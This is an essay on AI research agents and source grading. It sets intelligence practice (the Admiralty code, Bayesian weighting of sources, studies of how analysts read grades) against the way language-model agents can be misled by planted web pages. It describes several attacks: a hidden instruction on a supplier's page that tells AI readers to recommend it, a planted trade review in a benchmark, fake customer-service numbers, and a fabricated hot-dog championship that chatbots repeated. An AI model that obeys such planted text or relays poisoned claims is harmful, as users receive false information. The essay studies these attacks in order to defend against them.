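# Source grading and deception detection for AI research agents: lessons from intelligence practice

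## Research agents, planted sources and the comparison with intelligence work

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads sources and writes a report with little human direction. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research, and these products can go through hundreds of web pages in minutes or tens of minutes. The person who asked the question reads the report and few, if any, of the pages behind it. Anyone who can get a page into the agent's search results therefore has some chance of changing what that person believes. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this risk through each stage of the agent's work.

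A planted source is a page, document or informant that somebody puts in an investigator's path to make them believe something false. Intelligence services have faced planted sources for decades. Their defenses include grades for sources, rules for judging whether two reports are independent, checklists for spotting deception, and procedures for comparing rival explanations. How much of this applies to a language model agent depends on how the agent works and where someone planting sources can reach it.

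### How a research agent works

The simplest research agent needs three actions, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists as search, fetch and stop. A search returns results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. A fetch returns the raw text of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes its report from the question and the pages it has gathered.

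Working systems put more between the pool and the report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, describe an agent that carries a "research state" from step to step: its current plan, the evidence so far and its own working notes. At each step it picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), gets some output, and folds that output into the state:

new state = U(old state, action, output)

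Here U is whatever procedure the system uses to update its state. After the last step, the agent writes the report from the final state. Only searching and reading bring in outside text. In the other three actions, the model writes the text itself, based partly on what it has read.

Suppose somebody asks an agent which of three heat pump makers has the fewest breakdowns in cold climates. The agent first splits the question into failure rates, warranty claims and field trials. Then it searches, and the results are the first outside text it takes in. Publishers wrote the titles and extracts, and a search engine chose their order. The agent opens some of the results and takes in whole pages of outside text. It then takes notes, shortening a long article to a line such as "Maker B: 2% failure rate in field trial". If the note leaves out that the figure came from a dealer's blog, no later step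 will restore that information.

This kind of storage is common. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes three academic systems that keep a local store of trusted sources, interim findings and past searches, and write their reports from it. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, saves what it reads in a vector store, a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning, and searches it when writing. A false claim from the third page an agent reads can reappear forty pages later looking like the agent's own finding.

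What the agent has read also shapes what it searches for next. After reading a claim that one brand of compressor causes breakdowns, for example, it can go on to search for compressor faults. Luo and colleagues treat this feedback from reading to searching as a separate trust boundary.

An earlier survey, *Deep Research* (2025), divided the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Luo and colleagues split web exploration into two parts, because fetching a bad page and believing it are different failures. They also observe that most systems leave the model to judge each source implicitly, from its apparent authority, its agreement with other sources and its date. These systems give the model no criteria for that judgement, and it records no verdict that a reader could inspect. Methods from intelligence work could supply both the criteria and the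 record.

### Four kinds of misleading input

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, includes a question about which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records, read together, point to Brindle Components. An agent could give the wrong name for any of four reasons.

*Honest error.* A clerk types the wrong arrival date into a shipping log. Nobody meant to mislead anyone.

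Accurate material can become outdated. For example, a directory lists a supplier's certificate as valid, which was true in January, but the certificate lapsed in February. The agent has to notice the page's date to recognize that the listing may no longer be correct.

In one form of prompt injection, a supplier's web page contains a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to recommend that supplier. This can work because language models "do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

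*Planted evidence.* The benchmark's designers add one document to the collection that the agent searches, a short review in a trade publication that falsely names another firm, Orison Fabrication, as the one that met both conditions. The review is written in ordinary business prose and contains no instructions. All the records that refute it stay available.

Honest error and planted evidence can look identical, since a careless journalist could have written the same review. Zhu and colleagues rely on this similarity when they build false documents for their experiments, which they say model misleading material that an agent might simply come across, with no attacker assumed. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Honest mistakes are mostly independent, so a third and a fourth source will usually expose them, but a planter can write those sources too, and can choose a question on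 which few honest pages exist. A planter does not always need falsehoods, either. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

### Why defences against instructions miss planted evidence

Developers defend against prompt injection in several ways. Some use classifiers that scan outside text for instructions, and some train the model to give less weight to whatever its tools return, as *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains. Others mark where outside text begins and ends, or train the model to obey only instructions that arrive through a designated channel. All of these defences are based on the assumption that the damage comes from the model obeying instructions it should have ignored.

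A model that reads the review of Orison Fabrication picks up a false statement the same way it picks up every true statement in its report, without obeying any instruction. Even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, the review would be correctly classified as data and the agent would still use it. Telling the model to discount everything its tools return would not solve the problem either, because a research agent that did so consistently could write only from its training.

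Another approach fixes the agent's sequence of actions before it reads anything untrusted. This can stop a web page from making the agent send an email. Luo and colleagues point out that it cannot protect the direction of the research, because a research plan that ignored what the agent read would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

Filters for suspicious-looking text also do poorly. Luo and colleagues cite one study in which three common kinds (filters for statistically improbable wording, content-safety classifiers and paraphrasing) caught none of the manipulations that worked through meaning. Even an injection can get past a filter if its wording is ordinary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* tested classifiers on pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause and used none of the stock phrases of an attack. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on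 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A page that only reports a failure rate contains even less for a filter to detect. Catching it requires judging the claim or whoever is making it.

### Planted pages in the wild

People already publish pages for AI systems to find. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported on a campaign called Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers post fake customer-service numbers in a form that search engines and chatbots are likely to pick up. A traveller who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get the number of a professional-sounding call centre that offers to cancel it for far more than the official fee. The researchers' detection system found attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Wells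 Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear every day, many on government and university websites, and chatbots continue to use archived copies after the host has deleted the original.

The scammers poisoned the sources that the models consult and did not break into the models themselves, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) stresses. The problem therefore did not fit the ordinary security process. Google told the researchers that misleading AI output lay outside its reward programme for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible, because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected companies that the researchers contacted replied that their own systems were intact. The figure of 374 counts brands under attack and does not measure how often a chatbot passed on a false number.

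A much smaller case shows how little effort planting a source can take. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes an experiment for the BBC in which he posted an article on his personal website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing an invented championship in South Dakota. This took him 20 minutes. Within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). At first the chatbots sometimes said that the page might be a joke. Futurism reported that they seemed to treat it as serious after Germain added a line saying it was not satire, which would mean they relied on the page's own description of itself.

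Companies routinely use the hot dog stunt's technique to promote their products. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study of questions that ask for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

Swedish scientists also planted pages online about a disease that does not exist to see how AI systems would respond, according to the Slovak broadcaster ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). They gave the disease symptoms, scientific texts and a history, and included absurd clues such as a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Chatbots still treated the disease as real, and it later appeared in the scientific literature, according to ACSH's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026).

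All of these cases involve chatbots answering short questions, and a research agent that reads a hundred pages has more chances to find a contradiction. The cases show that planting happens and sometimes works, but they provide little evidence of how often. Surveys of bad recommendations don't provide that evidence either. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky shops appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's, but their operators may have built them to deceive human shoppers rather than chatbots.

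### The intelligence process

An intelligence service works in stages that textbooks usually draw as a cycle. A minister or commander asks a question, and the service decides what it needs to find out. Officers then collect material, someone evaluates each report as it comes in, analysts combine the reports into a judgement, and the service sends a written assessment to whoever asked. Each stage has a rough counterpart in a research agent.

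| Stage | In an intelligence service | In a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A customer's question becomes a list of things to find out | The user's question becomes a plan |
| Collection | Officers run informants, intercept messages, read publications | The agent searches and fetches pages |
| Evaluation | An officer grades the source and the report | Usually no separate step; the model judges as it reads |
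| Analysis | Analysts reconcile reports and weigh explanations | The agent takes notes and resolves conflicts |
| Reporting | An assessment states a conclusion and how sure the service is | The agent writes a report with citations |

The third row has the poorest match. Many intelligence services and police forces write the evaluation down, for instance in the Admiralty code, a two-character grade with one mark for the source and one for the claim. The grade stays with the report, so an analyst who has never met the informant still knows how much to rely on what the informant said. Most research agents record no such grade. Their citations show where a claim came from, but not whether the agent had any reason to trust it.

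Intelligence services also separate recruiting from grading, since the officer who recruits an informant has a stake in the informant being genuine. In a simple research agent, one model writes the query, picks the page, reads it, judges it and builds the conclusion on it. A developer could come closer to the services' arrangement by giving the grading to a second model that never sees the plan.

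### Where the comparison is weak

A case officer can meet the same informant for years, ask follow-up questions, set tasks to which the service already knows the answer, and check whether earlier reports came true. An AI research agent reads thousands of pages by strangers, most of them only once, with no chance to ask the authors how they know what they claim. Methods that rely on a source's track record are therefore at a disadvantage on the open web, where the agent has no such record for most pages.

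However, the agent can check claims more easily than any intelligence agency could. To test a customer-service number, it can open the airline's own website, which is roughly what Dark Sourcery advises people to do. To test Germain's championship, it can search for any mention of the event on a site that Germain does not control. Each check takes a few seconds. An officer with a report from inside a foreign ministry cannot ask the ministry to confirm it, and much of the intelligence literature is about what to do when direct checks are impossible. Some of the caution in that literature may be unnecessary for an agent that can check a claim directly.

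The adversaries differ as well. A hostile service targets one agency and may spend years on a single double agent. A web planter typically targets whoever happens to ask, and does not know the exact queries because the agent composes and rewrites them itself. Luo and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the topic. But a web planter can find out which part of a story raised doubts more quickly and easily than deceivers in espionage usually can. Anyone can put a question to a public chatbot, read the answer and adjust the page, as Germain did when chatbots' answers suggested he might be joking.

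### Faithful application

A developer can easily add a grading scheme to an agent's instructions, and the agent will fill its report with grades, but it may not apply the scheme faithfully. Faithful application means that the scheme's criteria determine each grade and the grade determines how strongly the agent states its conclusion.

The definition has two links, one from criteria to grade and one from grade to conclusion, and either can fail on its own. To test the first, an experimenter changes a fact that the method names, such as whether the author could have seen the event, and checks whether the grade changes. Changing something the method treats as irrelevant, such as the page's layout, should not affect the grade. To test the second, the experimenter replaces a high grade with a low one, keeps everything else the same, and reads the report. If the agent still states the claim without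 qualification, the grade did not affect its conclusion.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why the second link needs its own test. They kept a false document only if five models, each able to search the web, had all classified it as misleading. Three of those models also drove the research agents in the main experiment, yet the agents still often adopted the false conclusions. The models could recognise the documents when asked, but during a long piece of research they either did not reliably do so or did not act on it. Nobody had asked the agents for grades, so this was not strictly a failure to apply a method. It does show that a model that can spot a bad source will not necessarily refuse to rely on it.

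*DRNOISE* gives the same distinction a formula. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation of the false claim before it stops searching. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer when it has found no refutation, and δ₁ the probability that it does so even though it has found one. Its overall probability of giving the false answer is then

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

With the invented values r = 0.8, δ₀ = 0.9 and δ₁ = 0.5, d is 0.58. Even if better searching raised r to 1, the agent would still be wrong half the time. Any further improvement has to come from lowering δ₁, which depends on what the agent does with a refutation it has found. One way to lower δ₁ is to make the grade govern the conclusion.

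Applying a method faithfully is a separate standard from reaching the right answer. An agent can follow a poor method exactly and reach a false conclusion, or ignore its own source grades and happen to name the correct supplier. An experimenter who scores only the final answers will give the second agent full marks without learning whether the method helped.

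## Grading the source and the claim separately

The Admiralty code came out of British naval intelligence around the start of the Second World War. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code NATO 6x6 System* traces it to the Director of Naval Intelligence in 1939. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, often received several reports about the same thing weeks or months apart. According to SANS, a company that trains cybersecurity staff, the Admiralty wanted uniform grades so that it could compare these reports.

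NATO later took over the code, and the current version is in a doctrine publication called AJP-2.1. The US Army has also used the scales for decades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the grades as they stood in the Army's field manual of 1971:

| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
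| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

NATO's labels have changed slightly since then. Grade 1, for example, is now "completely credible".

STANAG 2511, a NATO standardisation agreement of 2003, bases the letter grade on the source's history. An A goes to a tried and trusted source, an E to one the service has used and found unworthy of any confidence, and an F to one it has never used. B, C and D fall between A and E.

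The number depends on how well the claim fits what the service already knows. A claim gets a 1 only if the officer is certain that it comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. If the officer cannot guarantee that, but the quality and number of earlier reports make the claim likely, it gets a 2. A claim with less support gets a 3 if it does not conflict with what the service knows. A claim that tends to conflict with the target's established behaviour gets a 4, and one that flatly contradicts earlier information gets a 5. A claim gets a 6 if the officer has nothing to compare it with.

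F and 6 are therefore not the bottom of their scales. An F source may turn out to be excellent.

### Three reports

Suppose a service is watching a foreign navy and three reports arrive on the same day.

The first report comes from a harbour pilot who has reported for four years and has usually been right, so the officer grades the pilot B. The pilot says that a frigate sailed on Tuesday. Two earlier reports described the frigate taking on food and fuel on Monday, which makes the claim likely, but the officer cannot rule out that both originated with this pilot. The officer therefore grades the claim 2, making the full grade B2.

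The second report comes from an informant inside the naval ministry who has not been wrong in ten years. It says the navy will scrap all its submarines next month. But last week the service photographed workers fitting new batteries to those submarines, and the navy has just begun to train more crews for them. The informant's record has not changed, so the letter is A. The claim contradicts what the service has seen, so the number is 5. The officer passes the report on as A5 and does not average the two into something like B3. The informant's record will look even better if the navy scraps the submarines, but the officer may lower the A if it keeps them.

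The third report is an unsigned letter saying that a tanker has tied up at the naval fuel pier. Its author is unknown, so the source gets an F. A satellite photographed the tanker at the pier that morning, and the photograph cannot have come from the letter's author, so the claim gets a 1. An analyst would be mistaken to read F1 as a weak report, because the claim is about as well supported as a claim can be, although nearly all the support comes from the satellite.

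A research agent that followed the rule for F literally would give that letter to most of the pages it opens.

### Why the grades are separate

Grading the source and the claim separately keeps the informant's record from being counted twice. Suppose the officer had raised the submarine claim from 5 to 3 because the informant has such a good record. An analyst who received the report as A3 would see a plausible claim from an excellent source, and would credit the claim for that record a second time.

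Separate grades also protect the record of an informant's reliability. A service builds that record by checking which of the informant's claims turned out to be true. If officers accepted claims because of who made them, they would count a trusted informant's claims as true without checking, and an informant graded A for reliability could never lose that grade.

Separate grades also help an analyst decide what to do next, whereas a single middling grade would make the A5 and F1 reports look alike. After an A5, the obvious step is to ask the informant how they heard about the submarines. After an F1, the service may want to find out who wrote the letter and what else that person can see from the pier.

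The number's meaning is ambiguous, though. The Army manual that Samet studied defined it as the chance that the claim is correct, given everything else the officer knows. If that knowledge includes the identity of the source, the letter adds nothing. If it excludes the source, somebody still has to combine the number with the letter to judge the claim. The instruction to grade independently implies that the number excludes the source. But as Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the claim is true. A strict grader would have to ignore that record and put down a 6.

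### What the code leaves out

The harbour pilot's B is based on four years of reports about ships that the pilot watched leave. If the pilot now reports that the admiral has quarrelled with the finance minister, the grade is still B, although the pilot has never met either of them. According to Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how intelligence services could apply probability theory to testimony, the defence researchers Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticise NATO's rules on this point. The rules do not distinguish a source who saw something from one who heard about it, or take into account whether the source is competent to make the judgement being reported. Irwin and Mandel add that the same source's reliability can vary dramatically with the kind of information and the circumstances of collection.

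Tucker handles second-hand reports by tracing the path of the information and multiplying the reliability of each step. If someone with a reliability of 0.5 tells a colleague, and the colleague passes on 0.9 of what they hear, the overall reliability is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An officer who grades only the colleague will rate the source as very good. The 0.45 measures how much information gets through, not the probability that the claim is true, because a garbled report can still be true by luck and a perfectly transmitted one can repeat a lie.

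A source can have access to something without the expertise to understand it, as when a dock worker has a clear view of a new radar but doesn't know what it does. Tecuci and colleagues, whose 2016 work Tucker discusses, suggest grading a witness on several points, including access to the information, ability to understand it, honesty, objectivity and sharpness of observation. Tucker objects that a source need not understand a message to deliver it. That is true of a courier or somebody who photographs a document, but not of a dock worker who reports that the radar can track submarines, because that report is an interpretation and its value depends on whether the worker is able to make it.

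The letter does not record motive either. An informant who wants a visa has a reason to supply exciting news, and a company has a reason to praise its own product, even if both have been accurate before. Irwin and Mandel suggest that analysts ask directly about the source's biases and motives, as well as what the source expected to see and thinks the service wants to hear.

The letter has weaknesses even as a summary of the past. Many sources have made too few checkable claims for a percentage to mean much. One large lie can matter more than fifty accurate reports about trivial things, and an adversary can supply the fifty on purpose. A later section on controlled sources discusses this tactic. When a source has no history, there is no easy substitute for one. Pichon and colleagues proposed in 2014 to grade Twitter posts by features such as the author's follower count, posting frequency,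 and number of grammatical mistakes. Tucker replies that a well-written conspiracy theory with a large audience would score highly.

### How the two grades could combine

The code has no rule for combining a letter and a number into one judgement, and Tucker argues that probability theory supplies one. On this reading, the number stands for the prior, the probability that the claim is true before the new report arrives. The letter stands for how the source behaves, in particular how likely the source is to make this report if the claim is true.

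Suppose that, before the report arrives, the claim has a probability of 0.2. The source would assert it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, meaning that the report is nine times as probable if the claim is true. To apply the ratio, the analyst converts the prior into odds, multiplies, and converts back:

prior odds = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

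posterior odds = 0.25 × 9 = 2.25

posterior probability = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.69

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true and 80 are false. The source asserts 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. So 18 of the 26 claims it asserts are true, or 69 percent.

Both percentages in the ratio are necessary. A nervous informant might also report 90 percent of real attacks, but raise the alarm 60 percent of the time when no attack is coming. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the same prior of 0.2 rises to 0.27. Someone who remembers only how many real attacks each informant caught would think the two sources equally good.

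The prior matters just as much. If the claim had a probability of 0.02 beforehand, like the scrapping of the submarines, the source with a ratio of 9 would raise it to about 0.16, making the claim almost eight times as probable but still probably false. Tucker blames neglect of the prior for some intelligence failures, including the acceptance of trusted sources who said that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. In 1973 Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack. Tucker treats this as the opposite mistake, in which analysts relied on their priors when they should have updated them.

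The calculation also shows why the share of past reports that came true is a flawed measure of a source. In the example, 69 percent of the source's assertions are true when the prior is 0.2. With a prior of 0.5, 90 percent would be true, and with a prior of 0.02, most would be false. The source is equally able to tell true from false in all three cases, but an officer who graded it on its record might choose B, C or E depending on which questions it had answered, and a source can earn an A by asserting only what was already likely.

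Tucker also objects to the grade "confirmed by other sources", arguing that confirmation is further evidence and does not belong in a prior. This seems too strict, since an analyst who takes independent reports one at a time can use the probability reached after one as the prior for the next. But grade 1 does differ in kind from the other grades, because it describes where the support came from and does not directly state a degree of probability. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other on something highly improbable. The answer depends on whether the sources learned it separately, which the section on corroboration examines.

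Real analysts seldom know that a source asserts false claims exactly 10 percent of the time. They have to estimate the rate, and two analysts may estimate it differently. To do the arithmetic, they still have to state what they are estimating, and they can then see which estimates their conclusion depends on.

### How people use the scales

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades that soldiers gave to reports during a US Army field exercise. According to Samet's account of their findings, 87 percent of the reports that carried both grades had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). A1 and B2 together made up 80 percent, and B2 alone made up 74 percent.

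Good sources tend to make true claims, so even careful grading would produce some matching grades, and this pattern does not prove that the soldiers copied one grade from the other. But careful grading should also produce a fair number of trusted sources with doubtful claims and unfamiliar sources with confirmed ones, and the exercise produced few of either. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the answers the school considered correct. The officers differed from the school on about one source in seven and on almost half of the claims. A flow chart that led them through simple questions did not improve their grading.

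Samet studied the people who read the grades rather than those who write them. He gave the same paper tests twice, two weeks apart, to US Army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course. He dropped 12 whose answers were incoherent, which left 37. Of these, 21 had used the scales before, for a median of about a year.

In one test, each captain imagined two camps, X and Y, and knew that the enemy would attack one of them. One report named X and the other named Y. The reports differed only in their grades, for example A3 against C1, and in every pair one report had the better letter and the other the better number. For each of 100 pairs, the captains said which camp was more likely to be attacked. They chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second. Only one captain relied mainly on the letter both times.

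Samet also tested whether the captains saw the two grades as independent. He told them that a computer fault had deleted one grade and asked how likely each possible value was, given the other. Ten of the 37 answered as if the remaining grade told them nothing about the missing one. The other 27 expected the grades to match, such as a claim graded 3 from a source graded C. When asked directly, 24 captains said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

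The captains also estimated the probability that a report was true given its combined grade. On average, they gave 0.96 for A1, 0.81 for B2, 0.60 for C3, 0.32 for D4 and 0.14 for E5. For mixed grades, they gave 0.38 for A5 and about 0.75 for E1. A drop of two letters lowered the probability about as much as a drop of one number.

These averages can be checked against the calculation above. When the captains saw only the number 5, they gave the claim a probability of 0.21. Learning that the source was an A raised the probability to 0.38. The odds therefore rose from about 0.27 to 0.61, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. That is a small effect for a source described as completely reliable. The captains may have assumed that whoever chose the 5 had already taken the source into account, which the manual's definition allows.

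The averages also hide large disagreements. Individual captains assigned "fairly reliable" probabilities ranging from 0.40 to 0.80, and "possibly true" had the same range. They agreed much more about how the grades should be ordered. Samet compared every captain's ranking of the 25 combined grades with every other captain's and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be complete agreement. An analyst who receives a C3 can therefore be fairly sure that the sender rated it below a B2, but can't tell whether the sender thought it was more likely true than false.

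Half a century later, 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, took part in an experiment that Canada's Department of National Defence helped fund. Each analyst saw six combinations of grades, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, without any reports. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how accurate information with each combination was likely to be, how informative and trustworthy it was, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, most of whom had never come across the grading scales.

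This time the letter affected the ratings as a whole about as much as the number did. Analysts judged E1 slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no clear preference in the less extreme pairs, A3 against C1 and C5 against E3. The results changed when the question was how trustworthy the information was, instead of how likely it was to be accurate. Analysts then favoured the report with the better letter in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two, even though the question was still about the information and not the source.

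The results may differ from Samet's because the tasks differed. His captains had a concrete event to predict and a scale labelled "accuracy", while the later participants judged bare codes. Neither experiment shows how people weigh the grades when they can read the report and have a deadline.

The later experiment also asked for most of the ratings twice, to see whether people read the same code the same way each time. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) had reported that analysts were less consistent on mixed grades such as A5 than on matching ones such as A1. That would count against separate grades, since mixed cases are the reason to have two. But their measure of error tends to be lower for answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. With a measure that extreme answers do not lower, analysts in the later experiment were most consistent on moderately mixed grades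 such as A3 and least consistent on matching ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they rescored the 2023 data. They consider the question unsettled, because comparisons that held extremeness constant gave some support to the original finding.

Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, so working in intelligence seems to make little difference to how people read the code. But only 62 percent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, and officers who handle informants' reports every day might do better.

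### Criticism and proposed replacements

Irwin and Mandel also argue that a phrase such as "usually reliable" is too imprecise to convey a judgement from one person to another, and the spread of Samet's probabilities supports them. They suggest that B2 is popular because it is an "accountability sweet spot", a grade that presents the information as valuable without making the officer look reckless if the report turns out to be wrong. An A1 would expose the officer to more blame, and a D4 would raise the question of why anyone had sent the report.

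Caution is a plausible explanation, but the counts from the field exercise cannot confirm it, because a service that keeps its good sources and drops its bad ones will also produce many Bs. Separating the two causes would require comparing the grades with what later proved true. Caution would be the better explanation if an informed grader would have marked many of the B2 reports C4 or A1.

Samet wanted to replace the pair with a single number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source. An analyst who reads "0.7" has less to interpret than one who reads "fairly reliable, possibly true". Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale. Samet would have kept a separate record of each source's reliability for managing collection and as a fallback when nothing else is known about a claim. He recognised that the main obstacle is that people might not be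 able to assign such numbers well. Of the reports marked 0.7, about 70 percent should turn out to be true, and graders would need training and feedback to get near that.

Tucker would keep the two ingredients and require analysts to combine them by the calculation described earlier. Icard, whose work includes *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), instead proposes a grid of nine descriptions, which pair an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. This helps when deception is possible, because it separates an honest source who is mistaken from a liar who is telling the truth. But the grader has to decide whether the source is lying, which is often what the service is trying to find out. Another proposed revision keeps the Admiralty letters and numbers, divides them into finer sub-scales with definitions of authenticity and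 corroboration, and adds a prototype software agent to help apply them.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the code. It is short, and officers in many countries already know it. People agree on which grades are better than others, and that order may be all an analyst needs to decide which of forty reports to read first. Separate grades are also easier to correct. If the harbour pilot turns out to have been inventing reports, the service can find everything marked with the pilot's B and reconsider it. With a single probability of 0.8, nobody could remove the pilot's contribution without knowing how the grader had arrived at the figure. The replacements also haven't been tested against the code, and the researchers behind the Canadian-funded experiment say this comparison still needs to be done.

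Most of the code's omissions come from fitting an evaluation into two characters. A program can easily store the reasons next to the grade. For the harbour pilot's first report, it could record that the pilot watched the frigate leave, that most of the pilot's earlier reports on ship movements proved correct, and that the two reports about Monday's loading may have come from the same person. An analyst could still sort reports by grade, and would also have the facts needed to disagree with the B2.

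## How language models grade sources

An intelligence officer who grades an informant B can base the grade on years of that informant's reports. A research agent that opens an unfamiliar website has only the page, anything it can find by searching, and whatever the model learned about the site in training. Most experiments so far have tested what models learned in training. Models reproduce the published ratings of established news outlets fairly well, but do much worse with new sites.

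### How closely models match human raters

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the term. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

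The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but they were less accurate for reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32 percent of the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, or about 380 outlets, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35 percent. This may be because a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard checks, such as how an outlet handles corrections.

The researchers also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates outlets as having high, medium or low credibility. On the 916 sites that both services had rated, the models often matched more than 90 percent of MBFC's high and low ratings. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labeled about three quarters of the medium sites unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly between reliable and unreliable. The models had only these two labels, and neither is correct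 for a middling source, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could tell a B from a C or a D.

Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of sites from each political group. They do not attribute the pattern to partisanship in the models. Extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. Genre can have a similar effect. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that some models gave genuine entertainment stories less credence than genuine hard news.

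Agreement with MBFC is also an imperfect measure of success. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes MBFC's ratings as one person's opinions, and MBFC itself says its method is "not a tested scientific method". Its credibility score includes points for political moderation and web traffic. Suppose an outlet earns 3 points for factual reporting and 1 for medium traffic, with no other adjustments. It gets 3 more points and a high rating if MBFC considers it politically unbiased, but only 1 more and a medium rating if MBFC places it on the left or the right. A model could therefore match MBFC partly by recognising an outlet's politics or popularity. Still, the ratings are not arbitrary. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a correlation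 of 0.81 between MBFC's ratings and NewsGuard's.

### What the models go on

Loru and colleagues repeated their test, giving the models only the sites' addresses. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sites and wrongly included ones. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models kept most of their score without seeing any of the outlets' journalism, presumably by drawing on what they had learned about each outlet or on clues in its name. This doesn't prove that they ignored the homepage when they had it.

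The models also listed keywords to explain each rating. "Local news" often appeared for reliable sites, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. These lists are weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it produced its answer. Loru and colleagues infer from both results that the models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns instead of applying standards as a human rater would. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

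A more elaborate procedure did not solve the problem. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria, fetched a site's homepage and up to two articles, rated the site on each criterion and reached a verdict. Fifty Italian volunteers followed the same steps. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, the agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. The volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

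The agents usually ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, while the volunteers often put it last. But the agents judged every criterion, including factual accuracy, only from pages the outlet had published, so someone planting a source could make it appear open about its ownership by writing an ownership page.

An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), gave agents a search tool, but they used it for only 20 to 23 percent of 71 outlets. The instructions presented searching partly as a fallback, which may help explain the low figure.

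### When two sources disagree

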